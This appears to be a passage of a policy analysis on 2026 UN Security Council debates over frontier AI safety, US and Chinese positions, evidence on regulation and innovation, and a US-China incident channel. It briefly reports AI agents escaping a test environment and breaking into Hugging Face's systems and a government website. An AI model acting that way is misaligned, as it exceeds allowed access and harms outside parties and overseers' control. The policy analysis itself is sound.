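France held the Council's presidency in September and convened the meeting on the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. The debate a year earlier had covered AI more broadly.

By then delegates had a real case to discuss. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open-source AI. Just before the General Assembly debate, the UN Scientific Panel published a brief on the incident, warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got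 into a government website in June and accessed health statistics, including non-public data.

The harm in both cases fell on outsiders. A developer cannot claim that its tests concern only itself when they damage another company or when its agent enters a foreign government's system. The incidents show that an AI system can cross an organisational or national border without anyone sending it there, though they do not show that a catastrophe is likely. The claim they support is weaker than Guterres's, but much harder to dismiss as ideology.

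The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France first had to show that AI was a suitable subject. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

The Security Council has acted on this kind of danger before. In 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every country to write its own laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. A similar resolution on dangerous AI capabilities would fit Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals. But the United States and China could each veto it, and dangerous models are much harder to define than chemical weapons.

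France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged governments to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, an article from China's Xinhua news agency (尚 and 谭, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary argued that countries could obtain AI's large benefits only with regulation, which was almost the opposite of Washington's argument.

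The Russian delegate took a position between the American and Chinese ones. He wanted people to keep control of AI, but said each state should decide how. He also wanted international dialogue to be based on consensus and confined to governments.

### Kratsios and Fu

Kratsios spoke for the United States, as he had in 2025. He told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

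Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, wanted that dialogue to lead to global governance. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he called for the UN to be the main channel and urged countries to agree soon on a broadly supported global framework. He said developing countries should have a larger voice in it, because AI belonged to all humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

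The table also draws on other American statements and policies from 2025 and 2026, with their dates.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN authority | Dialogue must not become global governance | The UN should be the main channel and countries should soon agree on a global framework |
| Safety risk | Fast progress is no reason to pause; the Justice Department will keep watch | Countries should improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
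| Military use | AI can increase confidence in arms control (autumn 2025); opposed UN texts on military AI and nuclear command | Humans must always keep the final decision; states should avoid an arms race and attacks on civilians |
| Access to technology | Partners should build on American technology (February 2026) | Every country should be free to choose its supplier |
| Open-weight models | No limits on American ones; limits on using Chinese ones under study (summer 2026) | Countries should encourage open-source AI |

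On safety, Fu spoke of "endogenous" and "derived" risks. In Chinese policy, endogenous risks usually come from the technology itself, such as a model that behaves unreliably, while derived risks are the wider effects of using it. These terms could include loss of control, but they also cover many smaller problems. According to Xinhua, Fu's demand that humans make the final decisions concerned military AI. In Shanghai two months earlier, Xi had asked for human control over AI in general.

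Fu was most specific about misuse. He wanted governments to crack down on terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs that use AI. Bessent had given nearly the same reason for starting bilateral talks in May. Both governments are therefore concerned about non-state actors, though their disagreement about the UN tends to obscure this.

Access to technology divides them more sharply. Fu condemned exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, which delegates understood to mean Pax Silica, though he did not name it. He argued that such groups endanger global security by splitting technical standards and making systems incompatible. He is partly right, because governments that use different tests and definitions will find it harder to warn each other about a faulty system. But incompatible standards are mainly a commercial problem, and China has been promoting its own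 standards through WAICO.

Fu also presented openness as a contribution to global progress. The Hugging Face incident supported his case. Clément Delangue, the company's co-founder and chief executive, told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself against OpenAI's agents with a Chinese AI model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

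The case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, since a model that refuses to analyse hostile code is of little use to someone whose systems are under attack. But a model without those restrictions would be just as useful to an attacker, and a single incident can't settle whether freely available models help defenders more than attackers.

Neither government offered to limit its own companies' frontier models. Before the session, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, and neither the US nor China supported the call. Roytburg mentions this briefly, but it is probably the most revealing evidence from that week about China's position, because Beijing wants the UN to govern AI yet did not join the call for binding rules. Fu's insistence on broad consensus would also let China resist any rule it disliked.

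### What the company heads and Bengio asked for

The Council heard from four invited speakers before the governments debated: Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Yoshua Bengio of the UN Scientific Panel. France had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements. Neither was among the invited speakers that 尚 and 谭 listed, so all three company heads who briefed the Council ran American companies. This was a missed opportunity, because the two Chinese companies build some of the models that most worry Washington, and diplomats could have compared their account of the risks with the American companies'.

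Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises most of the proposals. Stanciuc (2026) reports Bengio's call for frontier AI licences in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

| Speaker | Rules and standards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring what models can do and assessing their risks | Fast, accurate reporting, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats |
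| Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans that every country can accept, common tests, and ways to verify commitments | Notification of incidents that matter for global security |
| Delangue, Hugging Face | More open-source AI and less secrecy in companies | Compulsory sharing of complete records of what an agent did |
| Bengio, UN Scientific Panel | Licences for frontier AI, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism |

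All four asked for better incident reporting, although they disagreed about much else. The Australian case shows why, since roughly three months passed between the intrusion and the prime minister's announcement. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require them to warn a foreign government whose systems an AI agent has entered. A duty to report across borders would fill that gap without slowing research much.

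Bengio's request for a common definition of an incident is important because reporting only works if people agree on what to report. A narrow definition might cover only cases with serious damage and miss an escape that happened to do little harm, while a very broad one would overwhelm officials with reports of trivial faults. In the same week as Bengio's request, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

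Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would add little to existing law unless it required developers to do something specific, such as test their models for this ability and block dangerous requests. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits governments from developing these weapons by any means, and resolution 1540 requires them to stop non-state actors from doing so. Trump offered in 2025 to use AI to police the convention, so a ban looks like an easy place to start, but requirements for developers would start to resemble regulation and make American support less likely.

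It would be harder to persuade the two governments to accept licensing, under which a developer would need official permission before building or releasing a frontier model. Bengio's proposal would require Washington to accept the mandatory licensing that Trump's June order disclaimed, and Beijing to extend its checks on public chatbots beyond content to other dangers.

Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He also said that the most important choices "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". An earlier Reuters version of the story quotes him urging countries that compete and "don't always like each other" to cooperate, as rivals had done over earlier technologies.

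These speakers had commercial interests in what they recommended. Large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can meet common standards more easily than small ones can. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing these risks, a claim that also promoted the company. Delangue's company makes its money from open models, and he wanted more of them. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason to ask who would write the standards and who would check the results.

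The companies' behaviour also gives some reason for scepticism. Altman and Amodei both promised to slow down if they saw a threat, and Altman said that OpenAI had done so before. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to pace development. The releases do not necessarily contradict the promise, because the companies may have judged those models safe, but they show how little outsiders can tell from a promise that leaves the judgement to the company. Amodei's proposal for verification would address this if governments could agree on it.

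Delangue disagreed with the others on how to talk about the danger. He warned that human-like descriptions of AI and images from science fiction were spreading fear, and that fear should not drive decisions. He worried most about an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. This concern is close to China's argument about access. It is also an argument against Bengio's licences, since a licence that only a few large companies can obtain would widen the imbalance.

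### Positions a year after the 2025 debate

The American position on the UN had barely moved since September 2025, though Kratsios, in warning against drift, at least accepted that countries may talk about AI in the Council and elsewhere. That matches what American officials had been doing, since they had attended the UN Global Dialogue in July and agreed to talks with China. Trump's tone had hardened, from hoping in 2025 that the UN would play a constructive role to telling it a year later to stop imposing "the far-left agenda of globalist bureaucrats".

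The American position on AI's dangers changed a little more. Trump still called the warnings a hoax, much as Kratsios had dismissed existential risk in 2025, but he also promised that the Justice Department would watch the industry. That promise implies that the administration saw at least some danger.

China's speeches in the two years were very similar, except on autonomous weapons. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu wanted countries to prevent the emergence of lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. Fu reportedly asked that humans make the final decision, which is easier for a military to accept because, like the Lima statement, it allows the earlier steps to be automated.

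The main addition in 2026 was WAICO. Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join, but still asked for the UN to be the main channel. The two requests are compatible for now, since WAICO can run training and promote standards while the UN debates rules. They would conflict if WAICO began writing its own rules, because many governments that vote in the General Assembly have not joined it.

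## Does regulation impede innovation? The argument and the evidence

American officials usually give one main reason for resisting AI rules, which is that regulation slows innovation. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative sector", AFP reported, and Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he would not stifle AI's growth. Their argument combines five claims:

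- Complying with rules costs time and money, which slows development.
- A rival country gains from the delay.
- Rules protect large companies from small ones.
- Rules written early aim at the wrong risks.
- Existing law is enough.

Officials often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a requirement to report incidents would delay almost no one but could still cover the wrong incidents.

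### Compliance costs slow development

In 2025 the United States told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it would resist "unnecessary restrictions that could hinder progress". The word "unnecessary" implies that some restrictions may be worth having, so the question is how much harm different rules do. Economists have little direct evidence on AI rules, but they have measured the effects of labour and privacy laws, and some of the harms they found were large.

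*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies French firms with close to 50 employees. Firms that reach that threshold must fund a works council, set up a health and safety committee and meet other duties. If these duties discourage growth, firms just below the threshold should be reluctant to innovate, since a successful product would push them over it. The paper finds that the share of innovating firms does dip sharply just below 50 employees.

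Those firms might have differed from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also looked at what happened when demand for a firm's exports rose. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the limit responded much less. Using a model of the whole economy, the economists estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by about 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

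The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones. A firm that expects to cross the limit has a reason to attempt a radical innovation, because an incremental one would bring the new duties without much new revenue.

Little of this applies to safety tests of a few frontier models. The French rules affect many small firms that can avoid them by not growing. The American state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company is unlikely to keep its revenue below that level to avoid publishing a safety framework. The laws' computing threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer could stop training just short of it or distil a larger model into a smaller one. The French evidence gives good reason to expect some developers to do so.

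The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison because it regulates digital companies. It limits their use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the rate of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

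Many of the missing apps would have failed anyway, but developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting the value of privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

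The economists also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom 85% complained of administrative burdens and 36% said they did not know enough about the law's details. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. The study's main weakness is that GDPR covers any developer with European users, wherever the developer is based, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the app market could therefore explain part of the fall.

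This evidence supports Washington's case against broad AI rules that reach every start-up, one of the complaints in Trump's order of December 2025. It is much less relevant to testing frontier models. GDPR raised costs for a huge number of small developers and reduced what many of them could earn from advertising, while a safety test would affect only a few rich companies and would not change how they make money.

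Investment fell too. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), published by INFORMS, an association of analytics researchers, summarises a comparison of European and American technology ventures between January 2014 and April 2019. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. Early-stage deals fell by 34% and deals in data-related ventures by about 31%.

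Later work by the same three economists and a colleague, covering 97,717 deals, suggests that foreign investors accounted for most of the fall in investment. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025) reports that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, though this fall shrank over time. Deals by EU investors showed no statistically significant fall. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, looks at the industries most exposed to the law and reports a relative fall of 19.2% in rounds with American but no European investors.

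All these figures measure Europe's decline relative to the United States, not a worldwide loss of innovation. Some of the money probably went to American ventures, which is a real concern for a country that regulates alone. But frontier developers raise money on a very different scale from young ventures. INFORMS also lists uncertainty about enforcement among the likely causes of the fall, and a test with published criteria and a fixed deadline would create less of that uncertainty.

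*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) compares AI patenting before and after the announcement of GDPR, in countries that the law affected and countries that it did not. Patenting ended up lower in the affected countries, especially in cultures more averse to uncertainty. Of these studies, this one is closest in subject to frontier AI, but GDPR restricts access to data, which a safety test does not. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier work because developers keep many of their training methods secret.

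### Rules that encourage or redirect innovation

Other studies have found that regulation can help innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite research that found more innovation in American states after they introduced employment protection, which they did at different times. One explanation is that employees put more effort into new ideas when an employer can't use the threat of dismissal to take the gains. But another team studied the same state laws and found lower productivity and employment.

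The evidence on privacy laws is just as mixed. Yoon and colleagues cite one study in which companies responded by spending more on research and filing more patents, and another in which they moved from radical to incremental innovation. The French labour rules, by contrast, discouraged incremental innovation and pushed firms towards labour-saving technology.

Rules can therefore change both what companies invent and how much, and the effect depends on the rule. A requirement to test frontier models could plausibly lead developers to spend more on monitoring and reliability, which many customers also want, but none of these studies tested this.

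There is much less direct evidence on AI laws. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) points out that international companies may also follow the Act outside Europe to keep access to the EU market. If they do, economists can't treat American companies as an unaffected comparison group.

European investment figures are also hard to interpret because a single entry can change them so much. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that IT infrastructure seemed to take about 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025. Most of that came from one entry in the data, and the share dropped to about 28% when the study counted only EU members. Worldwide, very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment, and one such deal could easily hide the effect of a law or be mistaken for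 it.

The same study reports that a hiring index for 27 countries rose in 2024 and 2025 after three negative years. The AI Act evidently did not freeze hiring, but part of the rise was a return to the index's earlier level, and the study was not designed to isolate the Act's effect.

China offers a less precise test. Since August 2023, it has required checks before companies launch public chatbots, and its best open-weight model is now about three months behind the leading American models. The checks did not stop Chinese companies from competing, though the gap might have been smaller without them. American state laws are too recent for a useful before-and-after study.

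The objection that compliance is costly applies to some extent to every rule. It is strongest against rules that cover thousands of small companies, reduce their income or leave them unsure how the rules will be enforced. The main burden of testing a few frontier models would be the time it takes.

### A rival gains from the delay

Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump rejects a slowdown mainly because he sees AI as a contest with China. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau was more confident, saying that once Washington unleashes its private sector, "no state-directed rival can keep pace" (IANS). If he is right, the United States can delay somewhat without falling behind, though how much depends on the size of its lead.

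Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This gap is a rough guide to the American lead over China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

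The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Measured this way, it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so its size depends on when it is measured.

The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, therefore puts the gap at six to seven months.

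Government testers have reached broadly similar conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" on these tasks than the strongest closed American models. For general ability, Epoch AI calculated an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

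| Estimate | Ability measured | Time of estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General | First part of 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |

These estimates fit Bessent's figure of three to six months better than Trump's boast that America leads "by a lot". But they compare only released models. Companies on both sides may have better private ones, and Raschka notes that private models may have reached these scores earlier. A Chinese company could also keep its best model closed. Openness accounts for part of the gap, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, further than Kimi.

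Mantell and Stewart warn that some of Epoch's cyber scores rest on only a few tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to use one fixed set of benchmarks for models from different years, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era. The estimates are therefore better evidence that the gap is now a matter of months than that it is steadily closing.

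Suppose that American developers had to test each frontier model for 30 days before release. Trump's June order uses the same period as the maximum for voluntary government access. The lead that remains is:

*remaining lead = current lead − American delay + Chinese delay*

The table applies this to Raschka's 93 days and to 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch's cyber estimate, or about 198 days.

| | 93-day lead | 198-day lead |
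|---|---|---|
| Only American developers test for 30 days | 63 days left, about a third less | 168 days left, about 15% less |
| Only American developers test, but 20 of the 30 days overlap with other work | 83 days left, about 11% less | 188 days left, about 5% less |
| Both countries' developers test for 30 days | 93 days left | 198 days left |

Losing a third of the lead would be serious, so Trump's concern is reasonable if only the United States tests. But 30 days is close to a worst case. Developers need time before release to prepare safeguards and computing capacity, and testers can often work on a nearly finished model during that time. A later release would also delay Chinese companies' access to the model's outputs for distillation, which might slow them down a little too.

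Whether the delays add up depends on whether development continues during the test. If engineers keep building the next model, every release comes 30 days later than it would have, and the lead shrinks by 30 days only once. If each test stops all development for 30 days, a company that releases three models a year loses 90 days a year, which would use up nearly all of a 93-day lead in the first year. By this measure, a rule on when companies may release models therefore reduces the lead much less than a rule that makes them stop training.

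The case for equal delays depends on each government knowing that the other has actually done its testing, which would be hard to verify. China already checks public chatbots, so its companies probably face some delay now.

The American lead comes from computing power as well as light regulation. American developers have several times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and they would keep that advantage during a 30-day test.

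The fear of falling behind China is a reason to oppose only those rules that delay American companies more than Chinese ones. Incident reporting causes hardly any delay, so this objection doesn't apply to it. The same fear is a reason to require developers to protect their model weights from theft, because a thief could quickly erase the American lead.

### Rules protect large firms

In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that focusing AI policy on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents", AFP reported. The argument is economically sound, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, and a large company can spread it over more revenue. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but would bankrupt a start-up with $2 million in sales.

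The privacy studies support his argument. GDPR particularly hurt new ventures, and deals for those under three years old fell by 30.3% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS. Yoon and colleagues also cite research showing that strict privacy laws can strengthen large online platforms and make it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

The best way to avoid burdening small companies is to exempt them, as the American state laws largely do for their heaviest duties. Rules that apply only above a high revenue threshold burden incumbents but not their smaller competitors, so they may even help newcomers. A threshold can still discourage companies just below it from growing, as in France, but few companies both train frontier models and have revenue near $500 million.

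Kratsios's objection is stronger against licensing, because licensing would protect the companies that already had licences. A rule that every developer must be able to shut down its model after release would exclude open-weight developers, because they can't shut down the copies other people have.

Garekar reports that Trump's allies dismiss AI lab leaders' calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. The suspicion is fair, but executives who sincerely feared their own products would also ask for rules, so asking for them is weak evidence about motive. The text of a proposal is better evidence, because it shows whether small companies would have to comply.

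### Early rules aim at the wrong risks

Kratsios's phrase "speculative risks" also suggests that governments don't yet know what to regulate. He had made a stronger version of this claim in the Security Council when he dismissed existential risk as ideology.

By late 2026, at least one of the risks had been demonstrated in a controlled test. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security repairs for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws from the repairs and wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

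There were also signs of cyber risk outside the laboratory. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026, which some called "Black October", as the moment when cyber risks from AI began to materialise. Disclosure lets people repair flaws and does not mean that an attack has occurred, but Lambert also cites reports that emergency cybersecurity teams were under strain.

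Hacking is only one risk, and these cases don't establish how likely loss of control is. Kratsios also has a point about timing, because a law that lists dangers today could leave out next year's, much as China's 2024 testing standard left out weapons and self-copying. Computing thresholds can also become outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with less training.

A light scheme can miss an important risk just as a strict law can. The administration's own voluntary scheme reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

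Uncertainty is a reason to avoid detailed rules that are hard to revise, such as a permanent list of tests or a fixed technical design. It also strengthens the case for general testing and incident reporting, because both help governments find out which risks are real. Lawmakers can limit the damage from a mistaken rule by giving it an expiry date or letting a technical agency update its tests.

### Existing law is enough

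Trump implied at the UN that existing law could be used to govern AI when he gave the Justice Department the job of monitoring it. This approach is attractive because it punishes harm without dictating how engineers prevent it. A company can choose the cheapest effective safeguard and doesn't have to wait for an official's approval. This often works well for ordinary fraud or faulty products.

Existing law works less well for catastrophes. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent damage worth ten times that amount. Victims may also be unable to prove which model caused the harm, and a lawsuit cannot undo mass deaths. Officials may not learn of a danger in time to use the powers they have, because no federal law requires developers to report it.

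Government expertise is also limited. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the small federal body that assesses new AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. Prosecutors would probably need such experts' help to understand how a model had caused harm.

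The claim that existing law is enough is a good objection to new rules that repeat old ones, such as a special ban on fraud committed with AI, but not to duties to test and report, which federal law lacks. The state laws already create some of these duties, so an official who argues that existing law is enough has a weak case for suing to remove them.

### Beijing's parallel argument

China makes a similar argument about other countries' restrictions. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that at the Security Council in September 2025, Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for a "nondiscriminatory environment for technological development" and opposed "unilateralism and protectionism". Beijing says export controls and exclusive groups such as Pax Silica hold back innovation by denying countries technology and dividing their markets.

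The United States uses chip controls to slow China's AI development, so its own policy assumes that restrictions can impede innovation. China's smaller computing capacity suggests that the controls have some effect, though American companies also spend more on data centres. Yet Kimi is about three months behind the frontier, which suggests that the effect is limited, or that Chinese developers have adapted by using their chips more efficiently and distilling American models. Neither fact shows how advanced Chinese AI would be without the controls.

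China can consistently support safety rules and oppose export controls, because a safety test applies to a dangerous product whoever buys it, while an export control depends on the buyer's nationality. The United States can be consistent too, if its aim is to stay ahead of China and not to promote innovation everywhere. But Kratsios and Landau present their policy as good for innovation in partner countries as well, and those countries could lose access to American technology if Washington changed its controls.

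Beijing also makes trade-offs between development and security at home. Its April 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, published in July, required only effective measures to improve the data, and it required officials to give equal weight to development and security. Chinese regulators evidently worried about compliance costs too, so they softened the rules but kept the checks before launch.

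By autumn 2026, Washington's public position was more one-sided. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies were isolated in insisting that AI must accelerate without government ground rules. Even Xi's position contrasted with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

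## The Washington summit of September 2026: the AI dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the American and Chinese governments warn each other about serious AI incidents. Two days later, Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. By the end of that week, he and Xi had agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for the warnings Bessent had proposed. They had also named the AI dialogue from May and set a month for its next meeting. Their governments published only a few sentences about these agreements and left out nearly everything officials would need to know to send or answer an alert.

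### Bessent and He in New York

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that weekend to prepare for Xi's state visit. On Sunday evening, in the lobby of JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted the two leading AI powers to share a view of "common goals and common threats" and to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). His interest in AI had begun with the danger it posed to banks.

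The proposed notification mechanism was more modest than the protocol Bessent had described in May. That protocol was supposed to keep powerful models away from criminals, which would have required controlling access to the models in advance. A notification mechanism is used only after something has gone wrong. It doesn't restrict what either country builds or publishes, which probably made it much easier to agree on.

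China did not publicize the proposal. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentioned AI in one sentence, which said the teams had also held dialogues on "AI-related issues". The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted, and that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the talks. Although the mechanism was still only an American offer, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group was already calling it an "initial outcome" that other countries might copy.

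Four days after the talks, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had more precisely called the planned meeting the first under the Trump administration.

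The Commerce Ministry also described AI as part of the trade negotiations, in a round that covered tariffs, a trade council and an investment council. Sheehan had compared likely partners for AI talks in the spring, and the ministry was not among them. But the ministry's spokesperson regularly reports on the whole trade process, so his announcement is weak evidence about which ministry will handle AI.

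### What the presidents said

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, his first visit to Washington in more than a decade, and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. He told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he also said AI must develop under human control. He had used the phrase "always under human control" in Shanghai in July, so he was restating his position, not making a concession to Trump.

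Trump gave a different impression, writing in a social media post that he would leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. If he meant only that neither country would slow down, Xi may well have agreed, since Beijing had never offered to limit its own developers. Both governments had also treated recent warnings from AI company heads as a trick, and each suspected that the other would gain from a slowdown. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States, ChinaTechNews.com reports.

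But neither government published a promise not to interfere with AI, and Xi's call for joint action against misuse is hard to reconcile with such a promise. Trump's post is therefore poor evidence of what China accepted.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who had taken part in the New York talks, remarked on the lack of new results on AI. His remark fairly describes the dialogue, which Beijing had announced in May. The incident channel was new, but the two governments had only stated their intention to create it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also found no major breakthroughs, though it cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

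### The two published texts

The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's State Council published a list of eight outcomes the next day. The two governments issued no joint statement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI in full, and Li's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the whole Chinese list.

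| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
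| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

Apart from the names, the sentences are almost identical, so officials very likely negotiated them together. This was a clear advance on May, when the White House left AI out of its fact sheet and only Bessent spoke of a protocol. Both governments have now put the dialogue and the channel in writing, so neither could easily deny agreeing to them.

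The differences in verb and date are small. "Established" suggests the dialogue already existed, while the Chinese wording suggests the two sides were still creating it. But both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so both apparently counted the New York talks as an earlier one. An October meeting would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. The Korea Times linked the date to the presidents' planned meeting in Shenzhen. Neither government published an agenda or said who would lead its delegation.

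The two governments also disagree over what to call AI. Trump told reporters that Xi had accepted "super intelligence", according to webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026), and the White House repeated this in its fact sheet. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the new term. Asked about it, the ministry said that it "respects" and "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

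Having two names could cause trouble in an emergency. A duty officer in Beijing might take an urgent message about an "SI incident" to mean a machine that surpasses humans rather than a faulty software agent. The two governments could prevent this by adding one line to the channel's rules stating that both terms mean the same thing.

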